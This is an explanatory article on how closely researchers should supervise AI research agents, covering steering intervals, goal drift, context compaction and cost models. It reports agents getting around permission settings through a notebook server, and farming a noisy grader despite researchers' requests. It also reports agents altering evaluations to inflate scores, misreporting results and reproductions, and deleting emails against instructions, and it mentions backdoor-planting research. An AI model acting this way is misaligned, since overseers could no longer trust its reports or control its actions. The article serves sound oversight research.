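# How often to check on AI research agents: close steering and long unsupervised runs

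## What is the choice between steering an agent closely and letting it run?

A research agent is an AI system that plans, writes code, runs experiments and reports results by using tools in a loop. Machine-learning research suits these agents because its experiments are programs, so an agent with a terminal and a graphics processor (GPU) can investigate a question about a model and write up the answer. A person still sets the question and judges the answer, and can check the work every few minutes, a few times a day, or only at the end. Frequent checks take up the person's time and slow the agent down, but if checks are rare, an early mistake can spoil many hours of work before anyone notices.

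Researchers at AI companies already make this choice daily. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks studying how Anthropic uses its own models. It found that human researchers remain in control and use the models largely as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### What the agent does

The agent starts by reading the existing training code and any accompanying notes. It proposes a change, such as a new learning rate or a different mix of training text, and edits the code. Then it launches a training run or an evaluation, waits, reads the results from the log and works out whether the change helped. It then either tries something else or writes its report. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes machine-learning research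 in much the same way, and its agents run the whole loop without human intervention.

Andrej Karpathy (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI, published a small version called autoresearch. The agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improved, discards it otherwise, and repeats this overnight. Fortune (2026) reported that when Karpathy left it running for two days, it completed 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made training a larger model 11% faster. Nobody had to look at the other 680, because the agent kept or discarded each change based on a single number. The time limit also helps, because a hard cap on each experiment keeps any one failure from using up much compute, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

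Most research questions have no such number. *You and Your Research Agent*, based on several months of practice at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, separates agents that build software from agents that run experiments. A software agent can run the test suite until everything passes. An experiment ends in a conclusion, and a person has to judge whether it is right or whether it is time to accept a null result, because no test suite can show either.

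### The same job, steered and dispatched

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training text improves a small language model. The job takes an agent sixteen hours on one GPU. The agent spends one hour reading the code and writing the filter, and another hour and a half running the filter over the text. It then trains six models for two hours each, three on the old text and three on the filtered text, because a single pair could differ by chance. Evaluation takes an hour, and analysis and writing take half an hour. Her group always compares data sets by training every model on the same number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, but nobody has written this rule down because everyone in the group knows it.

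In the first version, she steers the agent closely. She starts at nine in the morning with its window open beside her other work, and every few minutes she reads what it has done and replies. She looks at some of the documents the filter would remove and asks for a stricter test of what counts as a duplicate. At half past twelve, the agent shows her its settings for the first training run, which have each model make one full pass over its own text. That would give the two sets of models different amounts of training, and neither amount is the one her research group uses. She tells the agent, it changes a line, and training starts. Because the agent asks before every launch, the GPU sits idle from half past six, when the third run ends, until she returns at nine the next morning. The report arrives at about five that afternoon. Sixteen hours of work took thirty-two hours and interrupted two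 of her workdays.

In the second version she writes half a page of instructions at five in the afternoon, starts the agent and goes home. At nine the next morning she finds a report concluding that the filtered text makes the model slightly worse. She needs forty minutes to find the line that set one pass over each text, which gave all six models the wrong amount of training. The filter is still good, but the thirteen and a half hours of training, evaluation and analysis that followed it are wasted. If the agent had happened to choose the group's usual budget, she would have had her answer overnight and spent perhaps an hour of her own time.

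A run is an agent's work on one assignment, from launch to the result it hands back. A check is a moment when the researcher inspects the work and can correct it or let it continue, and the check interval is the agent's running time between two checks. An intervention is a message or stop from the researcher that changes what the agent does. An error is a mistake or a departure from what the researcher wanted that requires the work after it to be redone. Close steering means working with check intervals of seconds to minutes, much as two programmers do when they share a screen. End review means letting the run finish unsupervised and inspecting only its result.

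### Between the two

Nothing forces a researcher to one end or the other, and most practical arrangements lie somewhere between.

The closest form of steering is approval of each action, where the agent stops before every command or file edit until the researcher agrees. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex have permission settings for this. The settings guard against harmful commands better than against bad experiments. A person who approves eighty small edits in a morning can easily miss that one of them sets the wrong amount of training. Agents can also get around the settings. When permission settings at Goodfire blocked agents from installing software from the command line, the agents issued the same command through a notebook server that the settings did not cover.

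With plan approval, the agent reads the code, writes a plan and pauses once for the researcher to correct it, then carries it out alone. This would have saved the overnight run if the plan had specified how long to train, which plans often don't.

Milestone checks pause the agent between stages of the work, such as hypothesis, experiment design, coding and analysis. *Agentic AI in Research*, a handbook page from Harvard's Kempner Institute, advises researchers to review and steer at these points and to keep fuller autonomy for well-scoped tasks with low stakes. In the data job, a single check after the filter and before the first launch, two and a half hours into the run, would have caught the error.

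In an even looser arrangement, the agent runs until something looks wrong and the researcher or a monitor stops it. The researcher might check a loss curve from home, while a monitor is a second AI system that reads the agent's work during the run. Simple rules can do some of this checking. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which has agents build medical models, instructs the agent to kill any training run that exceeds its time budget by more than ten minutes and to revert any change that made results worse. Rules like these catch crashes and runaway jobs, but they would not have flagged anything in the overnight story, where every run finished normally and every log looked healthy.

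With end review, the last position on the range, people can still set limits in advance, such as a budget and a maximum number of loops, but they don't judge the work until the agent has produced its result.

### What the researcher trades

Frequent checks take up the researcher's attention. They also leave the agent, and any hardware it has reserved, idle until she notices and answers each question. Rare checks free her for other work and keep the hardware busy, but any error spreads until the next check, and the compute used after the error is wasted. Someone still has to read the output, and Goodfire reports that human validation time is increasingly the bottleneck on its projects.

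How closely to steer an agent depends a good deal on how much money and computing time each experiment takes. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (October 2025) study AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS). A language model proposes an algorithm for a problem in computer systems, such as scheduling jobs or balancing load, a simulator scores the proposal, and the better proposals go into the next prompt. Each case study took a few hours and cost at most several tens of dollars, so a wasted run was a small loss. They also identify problems where one cycle takes more than twelve hours of GPU time, which makes a wasted run a larger loss.

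A loop can also waste compute without containing any error. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) found in public logs of such loops that 70% of the changes helped in the first two iterations, but only 43% did from the sixth iteration on. The loop discards the useless changes by itself, but it needs a training run to identify each one.

Cheng and colleagues list as an open challenge how best to balance synchronous interfaces (interactive assistants like Cursor) and asynchronous ones (autonomous frameworks like OpenEvolve). They see the difficulty as defining when human guidance adds value and when the system should act on its own. Their design combines an automated inner loop with an optional outer loop in which a person watches the solutions and gives high-level guidance.

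The researchers' own cases point in both directions. On a problem of ordering database transactions, their hints pushed the search towards worse designs, and the search without hints found a policy that was 30% faster. On a load-balancing problem, they thought hints would have prevented wasted iterations, and in general they found human feedback most useful when a search was repeating itself. Different students ran these single cases without extensive controlled comparisons, so the cases show that guidance can help or hurt but give little evidence of how often. Two months later, the group's longer follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), still listed the question as open.

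### Running time, human time and the time horizon

The sixteen hours of the data job are running time, the hours on the clock while the agent works. Running time can be longer or shorter than the time a person would need for the same task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete successfully, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. But a two-hour training run lasts two hours whoever launches it. In the data job, the machine spends fourteen and a half hours filtering, training and evaluating, and the agent spends an hour and a half reading, coding and writing. A person might need a day for the agent's part. In a pure coding job, an agent could do two days of human work in an afternoon.

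The best-known measure of how much agents can do is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

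One of the original paper's main authors argues in a note published by METR (2026) that a 50% time horizon of some number of hours does not mean one can delegate every shorter task, though people often read it that way. Some work, he says, is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where errors are hard to spot. The average also hides large differences between tasks. By METR's account, on tasks of about the length of its horizon, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a researcher who delegates a particular task may be facing near-certain success or near-certain failure without knowing which.

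Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

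METR's tasks are also self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, which most research lacks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse where the tasks called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

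### Why the instructions always leave something out

In the overnight story, one more sentence about token budgets would have saved the run. Longer instructions help, but they don't fully solve the problem. The researcher left that sentence out because the habit was too familiar to come to mind, and she has many such habits. Goodfire lists where a research project's missing context tends to be: in old discussions of results, in ideas that someone tried long ago and knows to be dead ends, and in intuitions that colleagues have built up over weeks of talk. An agent can't get this context by reading the code.

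People think of other instructions only after they see what an agent can do without them. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent invents models that are easy to interpret, and the prompt has to forbid the agent from writing out the answers to the interpretability tests instead of building a model. The follow-up paper by Cheng and colleagues has a starker example, in which the task was to spread the load of a mixture-of-experts model, a network of many specialised parts, evenly across GPUs. One solution scored well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy, which no one would have thought to write beforehand because no engineer would have needed it.

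Sometimes a researcher cannot yet write down what she wants. For the same load-balancing problem, Cheng and colleagues had to give the system a single score, and they struggled to decide how to weigh an even load against a fast algorithm. They settled on equal weights. They suggest that future systems could show researchers pairs of solutions and infer their preferences from their choices, which implies that people often find out what they want by looking at results. Checking on the agent gives a researcher that chance during the run. Without checks, the agent guesses at whatever she left unspecified and builds on those guesses. Over many hours this can lead to drift, in which the agent's working goal gradually moves away from what she intended.

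## How do long unsupervised runs depart from what the researcher wanted?

### A guess that everything else rests on

In the overnight data job, the agent's choice to make one pass over each text was ordinary, and nothing later in the run gave it a reason to reconsider. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes drift as emerging gradually from actions that each look plausible on their own. An agent that verifies its work before declaring it finished may still catch the deviation, but by then it may have put in a lot of effort.

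*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) had AI models manage the shares of a fictional hedge fund with profit as their only goal, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to invest in low-emission companies instead. Each model took over from a weaker one, GPT-4o mini, which had already given in to the pressure. The instructions came in two versions, and only one required the model to use the whole budget, including the shares the fund already held. GPT-5 mini struggled to follow the profit goal fully without this requirement but did so consistently when it was included. The requirement made little difference for most of the other models. Agents often wrote messages that agreed with the goal while their portfolios did not. The transcripts led the researchers to suspect that unclear instructions were the cause, but they could not rule out that some models read an unclear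 goal in whatever way suits their existing preferences.

One researcher who uses agents to study the inner workings of models finds that the agents tend to fall back on the field's standard techniques, even when the project has developed its own. This researcher estimates having to send them back to the project's documentation about a quarter of the time. Writing the instructions down helps, but agents can still revert to habits from training.

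### Chasing the score

Agents often keep pursuing a score after it has stopped measuring what the researcher cares about. For a personal project, one researcher asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to write an algorithm that redraws a picture out of polygons. The agent could use one set of images freely, and it received a score on a second, hidden set for each solution it submitted. According to its instructions, the set that counted was a third one, which it would never see. Its last 13 submissions were all variations of the same algorithm with different random seeds, chosen to get a lucky result on the second set.

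Resubmitting like this can raise a score because every score depends partly on chance. If the seed changes the score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of thirteen equally good tries will beat the typical try by about 1.7 points on average, and none of that gain will carry over to new images. People who run such loops call this lottery-farming.

A team that runs fleets of Claude agents on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, saw the same behaviour on a larger scale. The agents submit findings to a shared leaderboard, where each one is scored. One task was to collect evidence for a claim about Claude's influence on AI safety researchers and write it up as a blog post, which a language model graded. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the grader's scores were noisy, and they resubmitted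 the same text until it happened to score high. When the team noticed and sent messages asking for good science, the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score.

The team then ran the task again with a different model and sent no messages, and the agents went back to farming the grader. One of them restarted partway through with a fresh context, without its earlier conversation. It stopped resubmitting and began to gather data from a research forum, but when it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately returned to chasing the score. The restart had ended the habit, but the leaderboard that produced it was still there. A researcher who finds a run in this state probably has to change the original instruction as well as send a message, because a message may do little while the instruction still asks for a high score.

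### Refining a weak idea

An agent can also work on the right question but spend the whole run on a poor answer. The most detailed record of this comes from *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark built from five papers that machine-learning conferences singled out in 2025. For each paper, the benchmark supplies the data, evaluation scripts and baseline methods but withholds the method the paper proposed. The agent must devise and implement a method that beats the baselines. The five tasks are divided into 39 sub-tasks, usually different data sets or settings, and each task has one main sub-task.

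Their agent ran on GPT-5 and attempted each task three times, with a limit of twelve hours and ten dollars of model usage per run. It beat the strongest baseline in 1 of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run, on explaining the predictions of time-series models, also beat the published method. In that run, the agent kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors without repeating itself.

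Scores mostly stopped rising after about nine hours. When the researchers gave the best run on each task another twelve hours and ten dollars, most did not improve and spent the extra time on retries. In a separate test, the researchers told the agent the central idea of the withheld method, but the results remained poor. They concluded that carrying out an idea holds these agents back more than finding one. Many of these runs would have failed even with a good hypothesis, so getting stuck on a bad one is only part of the problem.

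The agents settled on ideas early. In one task, a model had to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. The researchers looked at more than twenty runs, and all of them used the same method under different names. It added a small set of weights and penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier categories. The task left the method open, and the prompt strongly encouraged a literature search. The agents often seem to have picked up their approach from the baseline code they were given.

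Once agents had committed to an approach, they explained away bad results. On a reinforcement-learning task, one agent described its pipeline as being in a strong state when its average return was about 17, against 3,395 for the baseline. Agents in this position blamed the settings or the length of training and kept tuning. In another run, Claude Code launched a training job that crashed, and the job's log file stopped growing at 12:57. Over the next eight hours, the agent checked the file at least six times and saw the same timestamp and size each time. It noted that the timestamp was stuck, but decided that the output was probably buffered and kept waiting.

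Garikaparthi and colleagues list the failures that kept recurring:

- overconfidence in weak hypotheses
- tuning small settings when the results called for a bigger change
- changing several things at once, so that results were no longer comparable
- settling on the first approach that ran
- poor use of time and hardware
- losing track of parallel experiments
- getting worse as the context filled up

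Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed similar limits, although Codex did better overall. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the success rate of 1 in 15 is probably out of date. The tendency to settle early has persisted, since the agents that exploited the noisy grader ran on later models.

### What a long context does to the goal

A model works from its context, the text it can take in at one time, which holds the instructions and everything the agent has done since. As a run goes on, the instructions become a small part of that text. Several groups have measured whether agents still pursue their original goal as this happens.

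Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues later used the same set-up. The drift score is the fraction of the budget invested in stocks that match the goal during an undisturbed baseline run, minus the same fraction during the test run, or zero if the test fraction is higher. An agent that puts 80% of its money in matching stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test run scores 0.2.

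In the harder version of the test, the agent had to pursue profit as a stepping stone before returning to its real goal of low emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the models drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch in any of 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell the old ones. Across all the models, failing to undo earlier work was a bigger problem than taking new wrong actions.

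Arike and colleagues then tested why length matters. When they replaced the profit phase with one repeated token of the same total length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that drift comes more from the model copying its earlier behaviour than from its distance from the instructions. They treat this as only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If it holds, an agent that has spent ten hours tuning settings may keep tuning them because its context is full of examples of doing so.

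Newer models drift less from their goals. Menon and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when models continued from the record of GPT-4o mini, which had drifted, Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too, and only the two GPT-5 models reliably returned to the goal. A researcher who lets a cheap model do the early work and hands its log to a stronger one may therefore pass on the cheap model's mistakes.

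*3D GameDev Arena* (2026) reports the most recent figures, from much longer runs in which agents build browser games over several hours and around a thousand model calls. Between 96% and 100% of the work stayed on the goal. Kimi K3's share dipped on the largest tasks, in the first quarter of the run. Staying on the goal is easier when building a game than when pursuing a research question, because the agent can see what it is making from the half-built game in the files.

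That difference matters when the context fills up and the software compacts it by replacing the history with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that about 81% of the 269 constraints users gave in 44 real coding sessions survived. Instructions about how to work, or what not to do, disappeared about six times more often than descriptions of what to build, which an agent can recover from its own files. In a separate coding benchmark, the first summary lost about one of the task's three rules against cheating, even though the prompt for the summary included an instruction to keep constraints.

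In a sharper example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent complies at first, but when the user asks it to continue after compaction, it deletes ten emails. The summaries kept at most 28.6% of a set of similar side instructions taken from real coding work. That is far below the 81% above, probably in part because the 81% includes product descriptions, which are easier to keep.

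The researcher's unwritten rule about training length in the data job is an instruction about how to work. Even if she had written it down, a summary made twelve hours into the run might have dropped it. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes extracting such constraints and storing them separately from the summary.

Replacing an agent's history with a summary may do harm beyond losing facts. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares what an agent does next when it has its full history and when it has a summary instead. Summarized recent events have a distorted effect on the agent's decisions, though the experiments cannot fully separate the effect of missing information from poor use of what remains.

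Some runs stop making progress. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovers. These meltdowns show no clear link to the context window filling up, so a larger window would not necessarily prevent them.

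Another way to handle a long run is to restart the agent on a schedule. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for thirty hours without a task. Every hour they reset each agent's session, which cleared its context but kept the notes it had saved in files. Most agents kept finding new things to do, though some had stretches in which they answered every prompt to continue with a single full stop.

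The notes also carried mistakes forward. One agent wrote in its notes that a rock on the island could not be placed, and only later discovered by accident that it could. When the researchers afterwards tested the agents on set tasks, deleting a false belief from the notes improved performance. A reset therefore clears the conversation but keeps any error in the files. In the data job, the mistake would likewise survive a reset if the agent had written "train for one pass" in its notes.

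### Changing the test

An agent can also raise its results by changing how they are measured. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Sakana AI in which coding agents propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. In one study, the agents had to improve the program that trains a small language model to solve maths problems. The baseline gave the trained model one attempt at each problem. In two of three runs with the Kimi K3 model, the agent switched to letting the trained model answer several times and taking the most common answer, which raises the measured accuracy without improving the training.

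The researchers asked for a better "training" algorithm but never stated in the prompt that the evaluation had to stay fixed. None of the criteria that the system checks results against covered changes to the evaluation, and its automatic evaluator also accepted the programs that made them. The researchers found the changes only when they audited the programs by hand afterwards. With those programs excluded, the Kimi agent still reached high scores faster and more consistently than the others, so it was a capable agent that had found a gap in its instructions. Similar changes turned up in other runs in which parallel agents could not see each other's notes.

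GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, followed the prompt so strictly that it never adjusted the training settings after changing the algorithm, which limited how far it could improve.

In an even clearer case from ResearchGym, Claude Code was working on a system that matches images with text in both directions. One configuration found the right text for an image 79.0% of the time but almost never found the right image for a text. Another did the reverse, finding the right image for a text 79.26% of the time. The agent reported the two high numbers together as the result of a single method, which no configuration could have achieved. The researchers discarded the result when they checked it.

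These departures are particularly hard to catch with end review because the researcher relies on the reported number to judge everything else. In the data job, she could find the wrong training length in the settings once a surprising result made her look. An inflated score is the result she was hoping for, so she has no reason to look.

### Telling drift from a better direction

Some departures are useful. The team with the leaderboard also asked its agents to plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, and to make it survive later training. The agents reached the maximum official score almost at once. They then built harder tests, used these to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor last. The team considers this by far the most successful of the three runs it describes, and a repeat went much the same way. The team thinks the agents pursued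 the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise their score.

In both this run and the maths study, the agents replaced the researchers' evaluation. The new test made weak work look better in the maths study, but it made good work harder to fake in this run. So knowing that an agent has left the plan isn't enough to tell whether it has gone wrong.

Capable researchers choose different directions, so even an agent with excellent judgement can spend a week on something other than what the person who set the question needs. This is a good reply to some researchers who argue that leaving the original goal for something more important can be the whole point of research, and that it should worry nobody if the agent reasons well about evidence.

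*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that agents have to adapt their subgoals as they work, which blurs the boundary between adaptation and drift, and that current testing has no general criterion for telling them apart. Comparing the work with the original plan is a poor test for drift. In *3D GameDev Arena*, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its first plan completely at the start of large tasks and 91.4% of the time in the last quarter, but it stayed on the goal throughout. Most of the off-plan work was on things approved after the agent wrote the plan.

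*Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) sets stricter rules for when an agent may change its hypothesis. The agent must give a physical reason for every assumption it changes. It must also set the new prediction and the planned test cases before running them, and only fresh runs count as support. The original hypothesis stays on record with its verdict. Widening a prediction until it covers the results does not count as a revision.

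They used these rules in a 136-hour investigation in which people and agents worked together to find out why a collapsing column of plasma radiates more energy than its motion can supply. The opening conjecture was that one process, magnetic reconnection, accounts for at most 10% of the excess. Their measurement mixed reconnection with other heating, so they reported the conjecture as unresolved. The work still showed how the shape of the plasma changes when the energy comes out. A reader can see that the investigation moved to a different question and why, and that the first question is still open.

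Asking an agent what it is doing gives weaker evidence than checking what it has changed and whether it gave its reasons before it saw the results, because those are harder to fake. When Arike and colleagues asked each model to state its goal at the end of a run, the answers closely matched the measured drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. But several of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested identified the right goal and still failed to sell the wrong shares. The team with the leaderboard puts questions to a copy of the agent's conversation partway through a run and finds this surprisingly useful, but warns that a model could lie.

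Suppose the agent in the data job finds that some of her group's evaluation questions also appear in the training text. It sets the comparison aside, measures how much the overlap inflates the scores, and notes that it hasn't answered the question about duplicates. A researcher who checks then and sends the agent back to the plan loses the more important finding. Suppose instead that the agent gets a disappointing result and switches to an evaluation on which the filtered text does better. A researcher who checks then can restore the original evaluation and redo only the work that followed the switch.

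## What does work on a wrong path cost in compute and time?

The error in the overnight data job spoiled thirteen and a half of its sixteen hours. A researcher who reviews the work only at the end learns of an error after the agent has already spent compute and time on everything that followed it.

### What a failed run uses up

Companies that sell access to a model charge by the token, and agents use many tokens because they reread their context at every step. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a test of agents that convert neuroscience data sets for reuse, the median Claude Code run used 12 million tokens in 56 minutes, and the median Codex run used 25 million in 62 minutes.

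The price of those tokens depends mostly on the model. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 research tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Model usage cost an average of $3.90 per run with LongCat-2.0, $16.50 with GPT-5.5 and $89.90 with Claude Opus 4.7, which also had the best scores. These figures are based on list prices without the discount for text that a model has already read, so real bills would be lower.

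GPU time can cost more than tokens. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one main result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. A run cost $12.21 on average, and GPU time made up 78% of that at $2 an hour for an H100, a common data-centre GPU. The study left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so these figures describe cheaper agents. Only 73 of the 396 runs that started succeeded, so each confirmed reproduction cost $66, including failed runs.

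Lost calendar time is harder to recover than lost compute. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project that used about 2,400 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,800 at $2 an hour. About 90% of the ten weeks was spent training or queueing for hardware. On a shared cluster like that, a faulty launch means queueing twice. The researcher in the data job has no queue, but if she restarts the agent at 9:40 a.m., it finishes in the middle of the night and she reads the result a day late.

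The largest loss can come after the run, if nobody notices the error. If she had believed the report that the filter makes models worse, her group might have dropped a useful filter, a loss that wouldn't show up on any bill. They might also have built three more sixteen-hour jobs on the filter if the error had favoured it. Li and colleagues found that agents can also carry forward misleading conclusions from earlier attempts, although experience from those attempts usually helped an agent's next solution.

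### A constant error rate

To estimate these costs before a run, a researcher needs to know roughly how often runs go wrong. The simplest assumption is that errors occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour of running time. If a run of T hours is divided into n short slices, each slice contains an error with probability of about λT/n. The probability that every slice is error-free is then about (1 − λT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λT) as the slices get shorter. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so a researcher who starts from scratch after every failure needs e^(λT) attempts on average.

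Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that a constant failure rate explains METR's data on task length. It models a task as a chain of small steps that must all succeed, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which is the same as METR's 50% time horizon.

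This model has one free parameter, and Ord judged that it fitted about as well as METR's curve, which has two. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

Ord measured time by how long a person would need for the task, whereas λ here is measured per hour of running time. The difference matters in the data job because the agent makes few decisions during most of the running time. An hourly error rate for such a run averages a few risky hours with many safe ones.

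Others soon proposed different models. In the forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, success depends on the hardest step, and longer tasks are more likely to contain a very hard one. If an agent succeeds half the time at some task length, it would succeed at tasks four times as long one time in five under this model and one time in sixteen under Ord's. Ord replied that he saw his model as a first approximation and expected a better one eventually.

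Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task, and found that the rate fell for every model. Ord accepted this in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A falling rate means agents do better on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones, than his first model predicted. Zhao (2026) has since shown, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that METR's curves cannot establish whether the rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. A constant rate is still the easiest model to calculate with and is good enough for a rough budget.

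### Pricing the sixteen-hour job

Suppose that an hour of running costs $40, a check costs $20, and the error rate λ is 0.05 per hour, or one error every twenty hours on average. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured them for this job. If nothing goes wrong, sixteen hours and one check at the end cost $660. Over sixteen hours λT is 0.8, so the chance of a run without errors is e^(−0.8), or about 45%, and the researcher needs about 2.2 attempts on average. The expected cost is $660 × e^0.8, or about $1,469.

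The same formula gives these costs for other lengths of run:

| Length of run | Chance it is clean | Expected attempts | Cost if nothing goes wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 82% | 1.2 | $180 | $220 |
| 8 hours | 67% | 1.5 | $340 | $507 |
| 16 hours | 45% | 2.2 | $660 | $1,469 |
| 32 hours | 20% | 5.0 | $1,300 | $6,439 |

Doubling the run from sixteen hours to thirty-two more than quadruples the expected cost, because each attempt is longer and more attempts fail.

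Forty dollars an hour is high for a job on one rented GPU but would suit a job that uses several GPUs and an expensive model. At $5 an hour, the sixteen-hour run would cost $100 if nothing went wrong and about $223 with errors, the same ratio as at $40.

Estimates of what agents cost per hour of work vary widely. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate costs for 2025 models, defining an hour as the work a person would do in that time. His estimates ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 at the task lengths that suited it best to $350 for o3 at the limit of its ability, compared with $120 for a human engineer. He saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising as agents took on longer tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagreed. In its analysis, the cost of an agent relative to a person has not risen from one frontier model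 to the next when each is measured at its own 50% horizon.

The $1,469 assumes that she throws away every failed run, including the work done before the error. In the data job, she could have kept the filter, which was still good. If she always finds the first error and resumes from just before it, she expects 0.8 errors over the whole job, and each one spoils the work after it, which is half the job on average. That adds 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 hours, for a total of 22.4 hours instead of 35.6, and the expected cost falls to about $932. To do this, she needs saved copies of the intermediate work and enough time to find the error. Finding it took her forty minutes in the overnight story, but $20 pays for only ten minutes at Ord's rate for an engineer.

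### Restarting or running several at once

Restarting takes little extra effort, but the attempts run one after another. She could instead launch three runs together at five in the afternoon. The chance that all three go wrong is 0.55³, about 17%, so she has an 83% chance of at least one clean run by morning. The three cost $1,980, even when the first would have been enough. If she launches three more whenever all three fail, the expected cost is about $2,377, compared with $1,469 for restarting, but the expected elapsed running time falls from about 36 hours to 19.

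The 83% depends on the runs failing independently, and often they don't. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs in METR's data, in which every run had the same outcome in more than four-fifths of the sets, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. GPT-5 always solves about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon and never solves another third. If it has even odds on the rest, a single run succeeds half the time. Three independent runs would then have an 88% chance of at least one success, but with this split the chance is only about 63%. Restarting never produces a clean run on the tasks the agent always fails.

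Three agents running the data job in parallel could easily fail the same way. With the same half page of instructions, they would all lack the rule about token budgets, and all three might choose one pass over each text. If the researcher instead restarts after a failed run, she can find the faulty line and add the missing sentence to the instructions, which gives the second attempt better odds.

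Someone also has to recognise the clean run, which is easy with an automatic test. Li and colleagues ran every task three times, and a program scored each result from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 across all runs and 0.790 when only its best run on each task counted. Counting only the best run raised the weaker models' scores more and roughly halved the gap between the best and worst models.

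Asking the agents is a poor substitute for such a test. In RECLAIM, agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, but the separate auditor, itself a language model, confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes when only 10 of its runs had succeeded, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 when 27 had. If two of the researcher's three reports conclude that the filter hurts and one that it helps, going with the majority doesn't help much, because two agents may have made the same mistake.

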